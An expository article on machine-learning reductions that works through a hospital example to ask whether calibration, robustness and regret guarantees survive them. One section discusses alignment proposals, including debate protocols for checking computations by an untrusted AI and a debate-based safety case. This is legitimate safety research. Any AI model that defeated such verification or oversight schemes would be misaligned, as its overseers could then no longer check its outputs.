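# Learning reductions and whether safety guarantees survive them

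## What a learning reduction is and what it means for a guarantee to survive one

A learning reduction is a procedure that solves one kind of machine-learning problem by using a solver for another kind. The original problem is the target problem, and the simpler problem given to the solver is the base problem. For example, a hospital that must send each new patient to one of ten wards can train ten yes-or-no predictors, one for each ward, and combine their answers into a single choice.

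People use reductions partly for convenience. John Langford, in *The State of the Reduction*, lists "laziness" as the first reason to use them, because turning a problem into classification makes ten or more existing learning algorithms available for it at once. There is also a theoretical reason. Without assumptions, nobody can prove that a learner will predict well, but one can prove the relative claim that good performance on the base problem brings good performance on the target problem, as Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues argued in *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks* (2005).

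In most such proofs, good performance means low average error. People who rely on a system whose mistakes are dangerous usually want more than that, such as stated probabilities that match how often events happen, answers that withstand tampering, or losses that stay small over years of use. A proof about average error does not show whether any of these properties carries over from the base predictor to the finished system.

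### The problem types

The hospital is the example throughout. Binary classification assigns one of two labels, for example by predicting from a patient's admission chart whether they will need intensive care within a day. Multiclass classification assigns one of k labels, such as the ten wards. Regression predicts a number, such as the length of the stay or the probability that the patient deteriorates. Ranking puts a set of items in order, such as the patients in the waiting room by urgency.

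A contextual bandit problem differs in its feedback. The learner sees a chart, picks a treatment and observes the outcome of that treatment but not of the others. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. In imitation learning, the learner tries to reproduce an expert's policy from a record of the expert's decisions, such as those of an experienced physician. Reinforcement learning covers the whole course of treatment. Each action changes the patient's condition and therefore the situations in which the learner makes later decisions, and the reward may arrive only at discharge. One course of treatment is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon.

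### The steps of a reduction

*Alternative Machine Learning Reductions Definitions*, another post on Langford's blog, describes a reduction as a pair of mappings. One turns examples of the target type into examples of the base type, and the other turns a predictor for the base problem into a predictor for the target problem. Between the two mappings, the reduction uses an oracle, a black-box solver for the base problem.

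Costing, a very simple reduction that Beygelzimer and colleagues include in their 2005 analysis, shows the steps at work. Suppose that 2% of patients deteriorate, and that the hospital counts a missed deterioration as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. This is importance-weighted classification, and an ordinary binary learner has no place to enter the weights. Costing therefore thins out the records. It keeps every patient who deteriorated and keeps each of the others with probability 1/50, which leaves the two groups about equal in size. The oracle, any binary learner at all, then trains on the thinned records. Converting the answer back takes no work in this case, because the hospital can use the resulting classifier as it stands. (With ten yes-or-no predictors for ten wards, most of the cleverness would lie in that last step.)

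By the theorem for Costing, if the classifier has error rate ε on the thinned records, its expected cost on real patients is at most ε times the average weight, which here is 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.98. An error rate of 5% means an expected cost of at most about 0.1 per patient. The error rate must be measured on the thinned records, because a classifier that declares every patient safe is wrong on only 2% of the original records but on about half of the thinned ones.

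### Error, regret and the kinds of reduction theory

A loss is the penalty for a single prediction, and the error rate is the average of the simplest loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In Langford's account, the theory of reductions began with the observation that every object on a computer is a string of bits, so a classifier that predicts one bit at a time can in principle predict anything. This often works badly. If each of 100 bits is independently wrong 1% of the time, the string contains an error 63% of the time.

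Error reductions repair this by bounding the target error in terms of the base error, as the Costing theorem does, but noise can make the bounds uninformative. If the charts predict deterioration so poorly that even the best possible classifier errs on 40% of the thinned records, the Costing bound allows a cost of 0.79 per patient, compared with 0.98 for the crude rule of treating everybody as an emergency. The bound is correct but nearly useless, and a better oracle cannot improve it because the 40% error comes from the charts. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) gives a starker case using one-against-all, the reduction that trains one yes-or-no predictor for each of k labels. An improved version bounds the target error at roughly kε/2, where ε is the base error. If noise keeps the base error at 2/k, which is 20% for ten wards, the bound allows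 the combined predictor to be wrong every time.

The regret of a predictor is its loss minus the smallest loss that any predictor could achieve on the same problem, so it excludes the loss that noise makes unavoidable on both the base and the target problem. A classifier that errs on 42% of the thinned records, where the best possible one errs on 40%, has a regret of 0.02. Costing multiplies regret by the same factor as error, so the excess cost per patient is at most about 0.04, however noisy the charts are. The regret transform is the function that bounds target regret in terms of base regret. A reduction is consistent if zero regret on the base problem implies zero regret on the target problem. The 2015 survey treats consistency as a basic requirement, which error reductions generally fail to meet.

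Some reductions are adaptive, meaning that later base problems depend on the solutions to earlier ones. Boosting, the best-known example, trains a series of weak predictors, each on data that give more weight to the cases its predecessors got wrong. The survey describes adaptivity as undesirable in general, because errors can propagate from one problem to the next, but the best reduction known for some targets is adaptive.

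Contextual bandits need another theory because the learner must also decide which data to collect, and a regret transform alone does not measure how much the learner finds out from each example. Optimisation-oracle reductions assume a solver that, given a dataset, returns the predictor with the lowest loss in a limited class H. Because H is limited, we can use standard statistical theory to work out how much data the solver needs, but a predictor outside H may have lower loss than the one it returns.

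### Three guarantees

A probability forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the patients it gives a 70% chance of deteriorating, 70% deteriorate. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecast that gives every patient the overall rate of 2% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help staff decide whom to watch. Papers on training losses also use "calibration" for a different property, a form of consistency, and Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) warn readers in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* not to confuse the two.

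The robust risk of a classifier is its error rate when an adversary may alter each input within a stated distance, for example by shifting every reading on the chart by up to 2%. A patient counts as an error if any permitted shift produces a wrong answer. A low ordinary error rate does not guarantee a low robust risk. A classifier could be right about 99% of unaltered charts and have a robust risk of 100%, if every chart were close enough to a boundary between the two answers for a permitted shift to cross it.

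Bounded regret applies to repeated decisions. Cumulative regret is the regret summed over all rounds, measured against the best fixed policy in some class, and a learner is "no-regret" if its average regret per round goes to zero. If cumulative regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, then the total loss over 10,000 patients is about 100 units higher than under the best fixed policy, or 0.01 per patient. The bound restricts only the total, so all 100 units could occur in one afternoon. Paul Christiano discussed this limitation in a 2015 post on online guarantees.

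### A test for survival

The 2005 paper supplies a form that can serve for all three. A guarantee survives a reduction if

target failure ≤ f(base failure), with f(0) = 0,

where f never decreases and "failure" is whatever the guarantee limits: calibration error, robust risk or regret. Beygelzimer and colleagues also require f to be continuous, and this condition does more work than it seems to. A function that is 0 at 0 and jumps to 1 at the smallest positive number satisfies the rest of the definition. It describes a reduction that works with a perfect oracle and promises nothing with any other.

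Even a continuous f can be too large to be useful. In *Error-Correcting Tournaments*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar (2009) criticized an earlier reduction whose transform was 4√r, because an average binary regret of 0.01 may then mean a multiclass regret of 0.4. Square-root transforms are common, and Cao and colleagues list the logistic, exponential and squared losses among those that produce them. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves both upper and lower bounds of this type for a broad family of smooth losses, so a tighter proof could not remove the square root for those losses.

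The problem gets worse when reductions are stacked, because the output of one transform f becomes the input of the next. Two reductions in a row, each with f(r) = √r, have a combined transform of r^(1/4).

| Stage | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Base problem | 0.0001 |
| After one reduction | 0.01 |
| After two reductions | 0.1 |

A base regret of 0.0001 becomes a final regret of 0.1. To guarantee a final regret of 0.01, the oracle would need a regret of 0.00000001. Linear transforms increase regret far less. The tournaments in the 2009 paper have the transform 5.5r, and multiplying by 5.5 twice would raise 0.0001 only to about 0.003.

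These figures are upper bounds. The 2015 survey reports that the exact coefficients do not predict which of two reductions will do better in practice, and that one-against-all often beats the tournaments despite its weaker theory. Whether the base problems suit the learner matters more in practice. This is a good reason to test methods before choosing one, but it is less reassuring to someone who needs the guarantee itself.

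The bound can also hold for the wrong quantity. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several ways a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely, including a shift in the inputs, a worst-case prompt from an adversary and a misspecified reward. In these cases, something other than f differs between the two sides of the test's inequality.

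A guarantee may fail to survive a reduction because the base learner's error rate was measured on the wrong distribution. The formula requires the error rate on the examples that the reduction generates, such as the subset of records that Costing keeps. This is harder to satisfy in reinforcement learning, because the policy affects which patient conditions it encounters.

Whether a guarantee survives a reduction may depend on the comparison class, the set of predictors against which regret is measured. Suppose three wards take equal numbers of patients, with severity scores of 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and the learner must identify the middle ward's patients using a single cut-off on the score. The best cut-off rule still errs on a third of the patients, so its regret is zero against other cut-off rules but one third against all predictors. Langford's blog post proposes transforms in which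 "best" ranges over a restricted set on both sides of the reduction. It notes that this is easy to show for Costing, but that little more was known.

The two problems may also differ in what counts as failure. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes two driving models trained to imitate people. Model A predicts ordinary trajectories on wide roads slightly better than model B, but handles rare hazards worse. Because hazards are rare, a model that assigns equal probability to hitting an obstacle and to passing it adds little to its average loss. Model A can therefore have the lower imitation loss even though it is the far more dangerous driver.

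### Why alignment researchers ask

Many proposals for making AI safe have the form "given a system that does X well, build one that does Y safely". For example, Paul Christiano's *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL* asks whether a good algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning would be enough to implement a safe and useful AI. "Good" here means low regret, so that over any sequence of episodes, the algorithm's total reward comes close to what a fixed policy, such as the behaviour of a particular human, would have received. Christiano thinks this premise assumes little, since any method that performs well across real environments could probably also do well at episodic reinforcement learning. The open problem is how to use such an algorithm to build a safe and useful AI.

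Adam Shimi stated a general objection to such constructions in *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post for the AI safety company Conjecture. Shimi's example is the claim that alignment reduces to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because researchers who could see everything an AI thinks and will do could catch every problem before it appeared. Shimi grants this for the sake of argument but replies that the reduction needs complete or almost complete interpretability, and fails if interpretability is "merely good or great". The idea that aligning one AI with one person would take care of many AIs and many people has the same problem. It requires an AI that has learned its user's deepest values, but researchers are much likelier to get one that follows instructions without killing anyone. Reducing alignment to a subproblem therefore helps only if the reduction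 tolerates partial solutions. In the discussion below the post, Shimi added that imperfect interpretability may still contribute to safety alongside other work, and that the criticism is aimed at the inference that nothing else is necessary.

This restates the continuity condition. Shimi's argument is informal and neither gives an f nor proves that none exists. In recent work, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua quantify the tolerance. They represent the intended behaviour by many separate requirements, each with its own loss, data distribution and threshold. They assume that some model meets every requirement by a margin γ, and that an oracle can minimise any weighted average of the losses to within ξ. If the oracle's error ξ is smaller than the margin γ, repeated calls to the oracle yield a random mixture of models that meets all the training requirements with high probability. The theorem does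 not establish whether the mixture also meets requirements absent from training.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) finds a similar limit using cryptography. It studies how a weak verifier can check a long computation by a powerful, untrusted AI when the computation relies on many human judgements. Its protocols work if the computation is robust, meaning that the final output stays the same when a small fraction ε of those judgements is wrong. The verifier can then spot-check, and in one version needs only on the order of 1/ε judgements. An earlier result of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that this is impossible for computations in general. Intuitively, if the output depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all.

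The deployment may also have to tolerate some errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues for safety in four steps: training reaches a near-optimal state of a debate game, a system in that state errs in at most a small fraction of cases, that fraction stays small during use, and errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. The last step holds in deployments where the worst damage from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Where one decision can do irreparable harm, a low error rate is not enough to establish safety, and Buhl and colleagues offer ideas for further research on such settings.

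## Building multiclass classifiers from binary ones, and training on substitute losses

One-against-all is the standard way to build a multiclass classifier from binary ones. To choose among ten wards, the hospital makes ten copies of its past records, one for each ward. In each copy, it labels a patient "yes" if they belonged in that ward and "no" otherwise, and it trains a binary classifier on the result. When a new patient arrives, it runs all ten classifiers on the chart and picks the ward whose classifier outputs "yes". If several classifiers output "yes", or none does, the hospital has to break a tie.

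Suppose exactly one of the ten classifiers is wrong about a patient, so the average binary error is 0.1. If the correct ward's classifier wrongly outputs "no", all ten outputs are "no", and a random choice among the wards is wrong 90% of the time, or nine times the binary error. If another ward's classifier wrongly outputs "yes", two wards tie, and a random choice between them is wrong half the time, or five times the binary error. With k labels, the factors are k − 1 and k/2.

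If the binary classifiers have an average error of ε, the basic guarantee is that the multiclass error is at most (k − 1)ε. The factor of k − 1 comes from the worst case, in which a classifier misses a "yes". In their 2015 survey, Beygelzimer and colleagues explain how to reduce the factor to about k/2 by breaking ties at random and giving "yes" examples more weight in training, so that the classifiers miss fewer of them. Both changes also improved results in practice.

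Neither change makes the reduction consistent. For example, a hospital patient might belong in cardiology with probability 0.40, neurology with probability 0.30 and surgery with probability 0.30. Each ward's binary classifier minimises its error by giving the likelier answer, which is "no" for all three wards because even cardiology is only 40% likely. The hospital then picks a ward at random and is wrong with probability 2/3, although always choosing cardiology would be wrong with probability 0.60. Every binary classifier has zero regret but the combined classifier has a regret of about 0.067, so no transform f with f(0) = 0 can exist.

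The loss can be much larger with more wards. If one ward out of ten has probability 0.46 and the other nine have 0.06 each, ten optimal classifiers produce an error rate of 0.90, when the lowest possible is 0.54. This happens only when no ward has a probability above one half. If one does, its optimal classifier outputs "yes", the rest output "no", and the reduction makes the best choice. A hospital whose admissions are mostly routine could therefore see a low average error rate even if the system assigned patients at random when the right ward was uncertain.

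### Predicting probabilities instead of labels

The hospital fixes one-against-all by replacing each yes-or-no classifier with a regressor that predicts the probability that the patient belongs in its ward. It then sends the patient to the ward with the highest prediction. It trains the regressors on squared loss, which is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). If the true probability is p, the expected squared loss of a prediction q exceeds the minimum by (p − q)². The best prediction is therefore the true probability, so perfect regressors predict 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for the doubtful patient, and the hospital sends the patient to cardiology.

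Beygelzimer and colleagues derive the regret transform by finding the cheapest way to cause a mistake. Let p\* be the probability of the likeliest ward and p the probability of the ward that the system chooses, so that the multiclass regret for this patient is p\* − p. The system chooses wrongly only if the prediction for the wrong ward is at least as high as the prediction for the right one. This costs the least squared loss when the two predictions meet halfway, at (p\* + p)/2. Each is then off by (p\* − p)/2, and the two squared errors add up to (p\* − p)²/2. The other predictions can all be perfect. Averaged over k regressors, the squared-loss regret is

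reg = (p\* − p)² / 2k, and therefore p\* − p = √(2k · reg).

For the doubtful patient, both predictions are 0.35, the average regret is about 0.0017, and the formula gives 0.10, the gap between 0.40 and 0.30. The same bound holds on average over all patients. It is also tight, because the regressors can make exactly this mistake, which produces the gap with the least average regret.

With ten wards and an average squared-loss regret of 0.001, the multiclass regret is at most √0.02, or about 0.14. With 1,000 labels, as in a system that assigns diagnosis codes, the same squared-loss regret gives a bound of √2, or about 1.41, which guarantees nothing because regret can never exceed 1.

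A better proof would not help here, because a regressor that has learned nothing and outputs 0 for every code and every patient can reach the base regret in the example. Its regret on each code is the square of that code's probability, and these squares add up to at most 1, so the average over 1,000 codes is at most 0.001. The k in the formula comes from averaging over many easy "no" answers. Anyone who checks such a system should look instead at the total squared-loss regret, summed over the regressors, because the bound in terms of that total is √(2 · total) for any number of labels.

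Beygelzimer and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, using linear predictors and training sets of various sizes. They plotted the error on the ten yes-or-no problems against the error on the ten-class problem, and the regression version did better throughout. Someone with only a binary learner can still use the repair, because another reduction, Probing, builds the probability estimates from binary classifiers and bounds their squared-loss regret by the average binary regret.

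One-against-all has also compared well with more elaborate schemes. Rifkin and Klautau (2004), in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification*, argued that it is as accurate as any other approach if the binary classifiers are well tuned, and supported this with controlled experiments and a critical review of earlier work that had found otherwise. One-against-all can fail when that condition isn't met, as in the earlier example of three wards with severity scores of 1, 2 and 3, where no single cut-off picks out the middle ward. All-pairs, the reduction that trains a classifier for every pair of labels, works there because one cut-off separates any two of the wards.

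### When some mistakes cost more than others

Cost-sensitive classification accounts for some mistakes being worse than others, as when sending a heart patient to general medicine may be a nuisance but sending them to orthopaedics may be dangerous. Each training example comes with a cost for every possible choice, and the learner tries to keep the expected cost low. Any supervised problem with a bounded loss and finitely many choices can be written this way.

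In 2005, Beygelzimer and colleagues reduced this problem to binary classification with a weighted form of all-pairs. For each pair of wards, the classifier predicts which would be cheaper for the patient, and the ward that wins the most comparisons receives the patient. The difficulty lies in deciding how much each comparison should count in training. Write c for the cost of a ward, shifted so that the cheapest ward costs 0, and L(t) for the number of wards that cost at most t. Each ward then gets the value

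v = ∫₀ᶜ dt / L(t),

and the weight of a comparison is the difference between the two wards' values.

Suppose that cardiology has a cost of 0, general medicine 2 and orthopaedics 8. L is 1 between 0 and 2, where it counts only cardiology, and rises to 2 between 2 and 8, where it also counts general medicine. The values are therefore 0, 2 and 2 + 6/2 = 5.

| Comparison | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cardiology and general medicine | 2 |
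| Cardiology and orthopaedics | 5 |
| General medicine and orthopaedics | 3 |

The weights add up to 10, as do the three costs, and the two sums are equal in general. The other half of the proof shows that a ward can win wrongly only if the classifier errs on comparisons whose total weight is at least half of that ward's cost. For orthopaedics to win, the total weight of the errors must be at least 4. The lowest-weight error that lets it win is getting the comparison with cardiology wrong, which has a weight of 5 and leaves all three wards tied on one win each.

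Together these facts show that the expected cost is at most twice the weighted binary error. Costing, the thinning procedure for weighted examples, removes the weights, and the bound becomes 2ε times the expected sum of the costs. If every patient had the costs above, a binary error of 5% would mean an expected cost of at most 1.

The bound is weaker than its factor of 2 suggests, because the sum of the costs grows with the number of choices. In ordinary classification with ten wards, each of the nine wrong wards costs 1, so the bound is 18ε. One-against-all has a bound of 9ε or less, although its ε refers to different binary problems. The 2005 result is valuable for its generality.

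Beygelzimer and colleagues (2009) state that Costing's bound holds with equality, so removing the weights loses nothing in theory. In practice, the thinning wastes data, and a single pass discards about 96% of the records in the hospital's deterioration example. The full algorithm repeats the thinning and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

The 2005 experiments used seven public datasets with artificial costs. Beygelzimer and colleagues tested weighted all-pairs with a single classifier for all the comparisons, as in the theorem, and with a separate classifier for each pair. With decision trees as the binary learner, both versions did well on a dataset about yeast proteins. Their average costs were about 30, compared with 36 for an established cost-sensitive method and 981 for ordinary all-pairs, which ignores costs. On a dataset about types of glass, however, the single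 classifier had an average cost of 722, worse than the 656 of ordinary all-pairs, while separate classifiers averaged 157.

The theorem also held on the glass data. The single classifier must have made many errors on the weighted comparisons, and the bound rises with those errors. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that the errors may have occurred because many learning algorithms assume training examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and this classifier's examples were not.

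### Codes and tournaments

All-pairs needs 45 comparisons for ten wards and 499,500 for 1,000 diagnosis codes. One-against-all needs only k predictions for k labels, but its bound gets worse as k grows. Researchers looked for reductions whose guarantees and running times would both remain good with many labels.

Output codes train binary classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions about groups of labels, such as "is the right ward one of these five?" Each label has a pattern of correct answers, and the reduction chooses the label whose pattern best matches the classifiers' outputs. In one family of codes, any two patterns differ in half of the positions, so the reduction can choose a wrong label only if at least a quarter of the outputs are wrong. The multiclass error is therefore at most 4ε, whatever the number of labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that some analyses get much better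 figures by assuming that the classifiers err independently. That assumption is hard to justify because noisy labels make the errors highly dependent.

Langford and Beygelzimer (2005), in *Sensitive Error Correcting Output Codes*, proved that a binary regret of r leads to a multiclass regret of at most 4√r, or to a cost-sensitive regret of at most 4√(rZ), where Z is the expected sum of the costs. They also showed that the reduction turns any online algorithm that minimises regret on yes-or-no predictions into one that minimises cost-sensitive regret, so bounded regret carries over from the base learner to the finished system. One drawback is the square root, which makes the multiclass bound much larger than r when r is small. The binary problems may also be hard to learn, since they involve predicting membership in an arbitrary group of wards.

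A tree is faster. The plain version splits the labels into two halves, trains a classifier to predict which half contains the right label, and repeats the process within each half, so a prediction for 1,000 labels takes ten steps. This reduction is also inconsistent, as the doubtful patient example shows. Suppose the top of the tree separates cardiology, at 0.40, from neurology and surgery, which together have 0.60. The optimal classifier chooses the pair, so the patient ends up in a ward that is right with probability 0.30. The regret is 0.10, which is more than under one-against-all. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2009) prove that every such tree with three or more labels fails this way on some distribution.

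Their filter tree works from the bottom up, like a knockout tournament. It first trains a classifier to choose between neurology and surgery. It then trains another for the final between the winner and cardiology, using only the patients whose correct ward is one of those two. If neurology won the first match, the surgery patients are left out, and cardiology wins the final by 0.40 to 0.30. The drawback of this filtering is that it makes the reduction adaptive, since each match's training set depends on the results of the matches below it.

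The multiclass regret of a filter tree is at most the depth of the tree times the average binary regret. The proof starts at the match that the best label loses. The regret of that match is the gap between the best label's probability and the winner's. If the winner later loses to a still less likely label, that match adds its own gap, so the regrets of the matches add up to at least the gap in probability between the best label and the final winner. Training and prediction both take time proportional to log k per example, which is the least possible, because writing one of k labels takes about log₂ k bits.

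A version for unequal costs weights each match by the difference between the two costs. Its regret factor is k/2, and training takes time proportional to k because the algorithm must read all k costs.

In a knockout tournament, a single wrong match eliminates the best label. An error-correcting tournament runs m knockouts side by side and eliminates a label only after it has lost in all of them. The m winners then play a final round in which later matches count for more. With m at about 4 ln k (roughly 28 for 1,000 labels), the multiclass regret is at most 5.5 times the average binary regret, and the running time is still proportional to log k. A larger m brings the factor close to 3, but the depth then grows in proportion to k.

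Beygelzimer and colleagues also show that an adversary who controls half of the match results can force the worst possible choice on any deterministic scheme whose matches all count equally, so for such schemes the factor cannot fall below 2. (This adversary changes the classifiers' outputs. Tampering with the patient's chart is a different threat.)

The next table gives the bounds for a base regret r of 0.001.

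| Reduction | Regret transform | 10 labels | 1,000 labels | Prediction time grows like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-against-all, squared loss | √(2kr) | 0.14 | empty | k |
| Output codes | 4√r | 0.13 | 0.13 | k² |
| Filter tree | depth × r | 0.004 | 0.01 | log k |
| Error-correcting tournament | 5.5r | 0.0055 | 0.0055 | log k |

For up to 32 labels, the filter tree has a depth of at most 5, so its guarantee is better than the tournament's, which has a factor of 5.5. The filter tree is also simpler to build. However, the rows are not strictly comparable because r refers to a different base problem in each, and a regret of 0.001 may be easy to reach on one problem and impossible on another.

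In the 2009 paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues compared the filter tree with the plain tree on 18 datasets, using two kinds of binary learner. The filter tree had the lower error in 30 of the 36 comparisons, which agrees with the theory. But on a dataset of 26 spoken letters, with logistic regression as the learner, the plain tree had an error of 35.3%, the filter tree 26.5% and ordinary all-pairs only 8.4%.

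A variant of the filter tree that keeps the tournament structure but trains a separate classifier for each pair of letters also reached 8.4%. In the standard filter tree, one linear classifier has to decide a match between letters that change from one recording to the next. A linear rule can separate two fixed letters far more easily.

### Training losses as reductions

So far the oracle has been a binary learner with low regret, measured in errors. Such learners rarely minimise the number of errors directly, because this is computationally intractable for many kinds of model. Instead, they minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother penalty that is easier to optimise. Using a surrogate is itself a reduction, in which the base problem is to find scores with a low surrogate loss and the conversion step turns each score into a label.

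In the usual set-up the label y is +1 or −1, the model gives the chart a score s, and the sign of the score is the prediction. The surrogate loss depends on the margin, the product of y and s, which is positive when the prediction is right. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, showed how to find the regret transform for any loss of this kind. They define a function ψ such that

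ψ(classification regret) ≤ surrogate regret,

where both regrets are relative to the best of all predictors.

To calculate ψ, take a chart on which the likelier label has probability (1 + θ)/2. Predicting the other label costs a classification regret of θ. In the simplest cases, ψ(θ) is the extra surrogate loss of the best score with the wrong sign, compared with the best score overall. (If that quantity is not convex in θ, ψ is the largest convex function below it.)

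With squared loss, (1 − margin)², the expected loss of a score s is 1 − 2θs + s² when +1 is the likelier label, where θ is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. The minimum is 1 − θ², at s = θ. Among scores that are not positive, the lowest expected loss is 1, at s = 0. Predicting the wrong label therefore has a surrogate regret of at least θ² and a classification regret of θ. The classification regret is thus at most the square root of the surrogate regret, so if the surrogate regret is 0.01, the classification regret can be as high as 0.1.

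Hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is 1 − margin when the margin is below 1 and zero otherwise. A score s between −1 and 1 has expected loss 1 − θs, which is smallest at s = 1, where it equals 1 − θ. The best score with the wrong sign is again 0, with an expected loss of 1. The difference is θ, so the transform is linear.

| Surrogate loss | ψ(θ) | Largest classification regret when the surrogate regret is 0.01 |
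|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.01 |
| Squared | θ² | 0.10 |
| Exponential (used in boosting) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 |

Bartlett and colleagues prove that no function gives a tighter bound than ψ. For every θ, some distribution and predictor have a classification regret of θ and a surrogate regret arbitrarily close to ψ(θ). The bound is useful exactly when predicting the wrong sign raises the surrogate loss above its minimum on every chart where one label is more likely than the other. Surrogate losses with this property are consistent.

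The square root is a worst case that depends on borderline patients. With squared loss, a wrong sign gives a surrogate regret of at least 0.01 for a patient whose probabilities are 55% and 45%, but at least 0.81 for one with 95% and 5%. A small surrogate regret can therefore occur alongside many errors only if many patients are close to the boundary. If every patient's likelier label had a probability of at least 75%, so that θ was never below 0.5, the classification regret would be at most twice the surrogate regret. A surrogate regret of 0.01 would then limit the classification regret to 0.02. Bartlett and colleagues prove refined bounds under a more general assumption of this type. Whether that assumption holds depends on the patients, so a better training method cannot make it true.

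Hinge loss avoids the square root, but its scores do not show how probable a label is. The best score is 1 whether the likelier label has a probability of 51% or 99%. A hospital that needs calibrated forecasts therefore cannot get them from a model trained this way.

The choice of surrogate also changes the comparison between multiclass reductions. The tournaments' factor of 5.5 applies to binary classification regret. If the matches use classifiers trained on squared loss with a surrogate regret of 0.001, their classification regret may be as high as the square root of that, about 0.032, which makes the tournament's bound about 0.17. The conversion from surrogate regret to classification regret thus reintroduces the square root that the tournaments were designed to avoid. With hinge loss, the same surrogate regret gives a bound of 0.0055.

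### Guarantees for the models actually trained

These transforms compare a model with the best of all predictors, but a training run searches only a limited class H, such as linear rules or neural networks of a certain size. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, argues that consistency over all predictors is not relevant to learning in such a class. Zhong cites earlier experiments by Long and Servedio, in which losses consistent only for the class in use performed significantly better than a loss consistent over all predictors.

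An H-consistency bound measures regret against the best member of H on both sides:

target regret in H + M(target) ≤ Γ(surrogate regret in H + M(surrogate)).

Γ serves as the regret transform, and M is the minimizability gap. For a given loss, M is the lowest average loss that any single member of H can achieve, minus the average loss from using the best member of H for each input. The gap is zero if H contains all predictors or if one member of H is best for every input.

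In the example of three wards with severity scores, the best cut-off for the middle ward errs on a third of the patients. For any single score, however, some cut-off gives the right answer, with zero error, so the gap for the error rate is 1/3.

The linear score with the lowest average squared loss gives every patient −1/3, and that loss is 8/9. For any single patient, some linear score has a loss of zero, so the surrogate gap is 8/9. Even if training finds the best score, so that the surrogate regret in H is zero, the bound on the target regret in H is √(8/9) − 1/3, or about 0.61. The trained model labels everyone "no" and errs on a third of the patients, which is the lowest error any model in H can achieve, but the bound is too loose to show this.

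*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* explains that the remaining terms reflect a real limitation, because driving the surrogate regret in H to zero does not in general drive the target regret in H to zero. Under general assumptions, any bound relating the two regrets for an arbitrary class must include these gaps. The paper adds that the gaps vanish in realizable cases, where the class contains a perfect predictor, and considers these cases particularly relevant to complex neural networks. Realizability is plausible for a large network on clean data, but less so for the hospital, where two patients with identical charts may need different wards, in which case no predictor is perfect.

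The paper's universal result is that, for binary classification, Γ grows exactly like a square root near zero. It assumes a convex loss with a continuous second derivative and non-zero slope and curvature at a margin of zero, and a class in which the scores for any given input can take every real value. The reason is the same as in the squared-loss calculation. On a chart where the labels are nearly balanced, the best score is a small distance from zero, roughly in proportion to θ. A smooth curve is close to a parabola near its lowest point, so moving the score back to zero raises the loss by about θ². The result does not apply to hinge loss because hinge loss consists of straight pieces.

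The paper proves the same square-root rate for the usual multiclass losses, including cross-entropy, the standard loss for training neural networks to choose among many labels. Since smooth losses share this rate, their bounds differ in how they depend on the number of labels n and in the minimizability gap.

For one family of losses with a parameter τ between 1 and 2, the transform is √(2n^(τ−1)t), where n is the number of labels and t is the surrogate regret plus the surrogate gap. At τ = 1 the loss is cross-entropy and the transform does not depend on n. With 1,000 labels and t = 0.001, cross-entropy gives a bound of about 0.045, while τ = 1.5 gives 0.25. But higher values of τ have smaller gaps, so cross-entropy is the clear choice only where the gaps are already close to zero. For some other combinations of loss and model class, including convex losses when an adversary can alter the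 inputs, Zhong proves that no useful H-consistency bound exists.

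## Ranking items with a pairwise classifier

To rank patients in a waiting room by urgency, a hospital can train a binary classifier to predict which of two patients should be seen first, then combine the predictions into a list. In the simplest version, called bipartite ranking, each past patient is labeled urgent or non-urgent. Among pairs with one patient of each kind, the ranking loss is the share in which the non-urgent patient is ranked above the urgent one. This equals one minus the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a standard measure of ranking quality. A random order has an expected loss of 0.5.

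Classifying patients one at a time and sorting them by the result can produce a very bad ranking when urgent patients are rare. If one patient in 50 is urgent, labelling everybody "not urgent" gives an error of only 2% but ties all 50 patients. If the tie-break then puts the urgent patient last, the ranking loss is 1. This method can multiply regret by n, the number of patients on the list. Balcan, Bansal and colleagues (2008), in *Robust reductions from ranking to classification*, proved that a classifier trained on pairs multiplies it by at most 2. Their reduction trains only on pairs of one urgent and one non-urgent patient, so even a single urgent patient appears in as many examples as there are non-urgent patients.

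### Turning comparisons into an order

The classifier's answers may contradict one another. For example, it may put Ann before Ben, Ben before Cal, and Cal before Ann. Every order of the three then disagrees with at least one answer. Finding the order with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known for long lists.

Balcan and colleagues instead rank patients by how many comparisons each one wins. Ann, Ben and Cal have one win each, so the order depends on the tie-break. Suppose the order is Ann, Ben, Cal, and only Cal was urgent. The classifier was right about Cal and Ann but wrong about Ben and Cal, so its error on mixed pairs is 1/2. The list gets both pairs wrong, so its loss is 1.

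By the theorem, ranking regret is at most twice the classifier's regret on mixed pairs, however noisy the labels are. A regret of 5% on mixed pairs therefore means a ranking regret of at most 10%. The same factor holds with several grades of urgency, if each misordered pair counts in proportion to the difference in grade.

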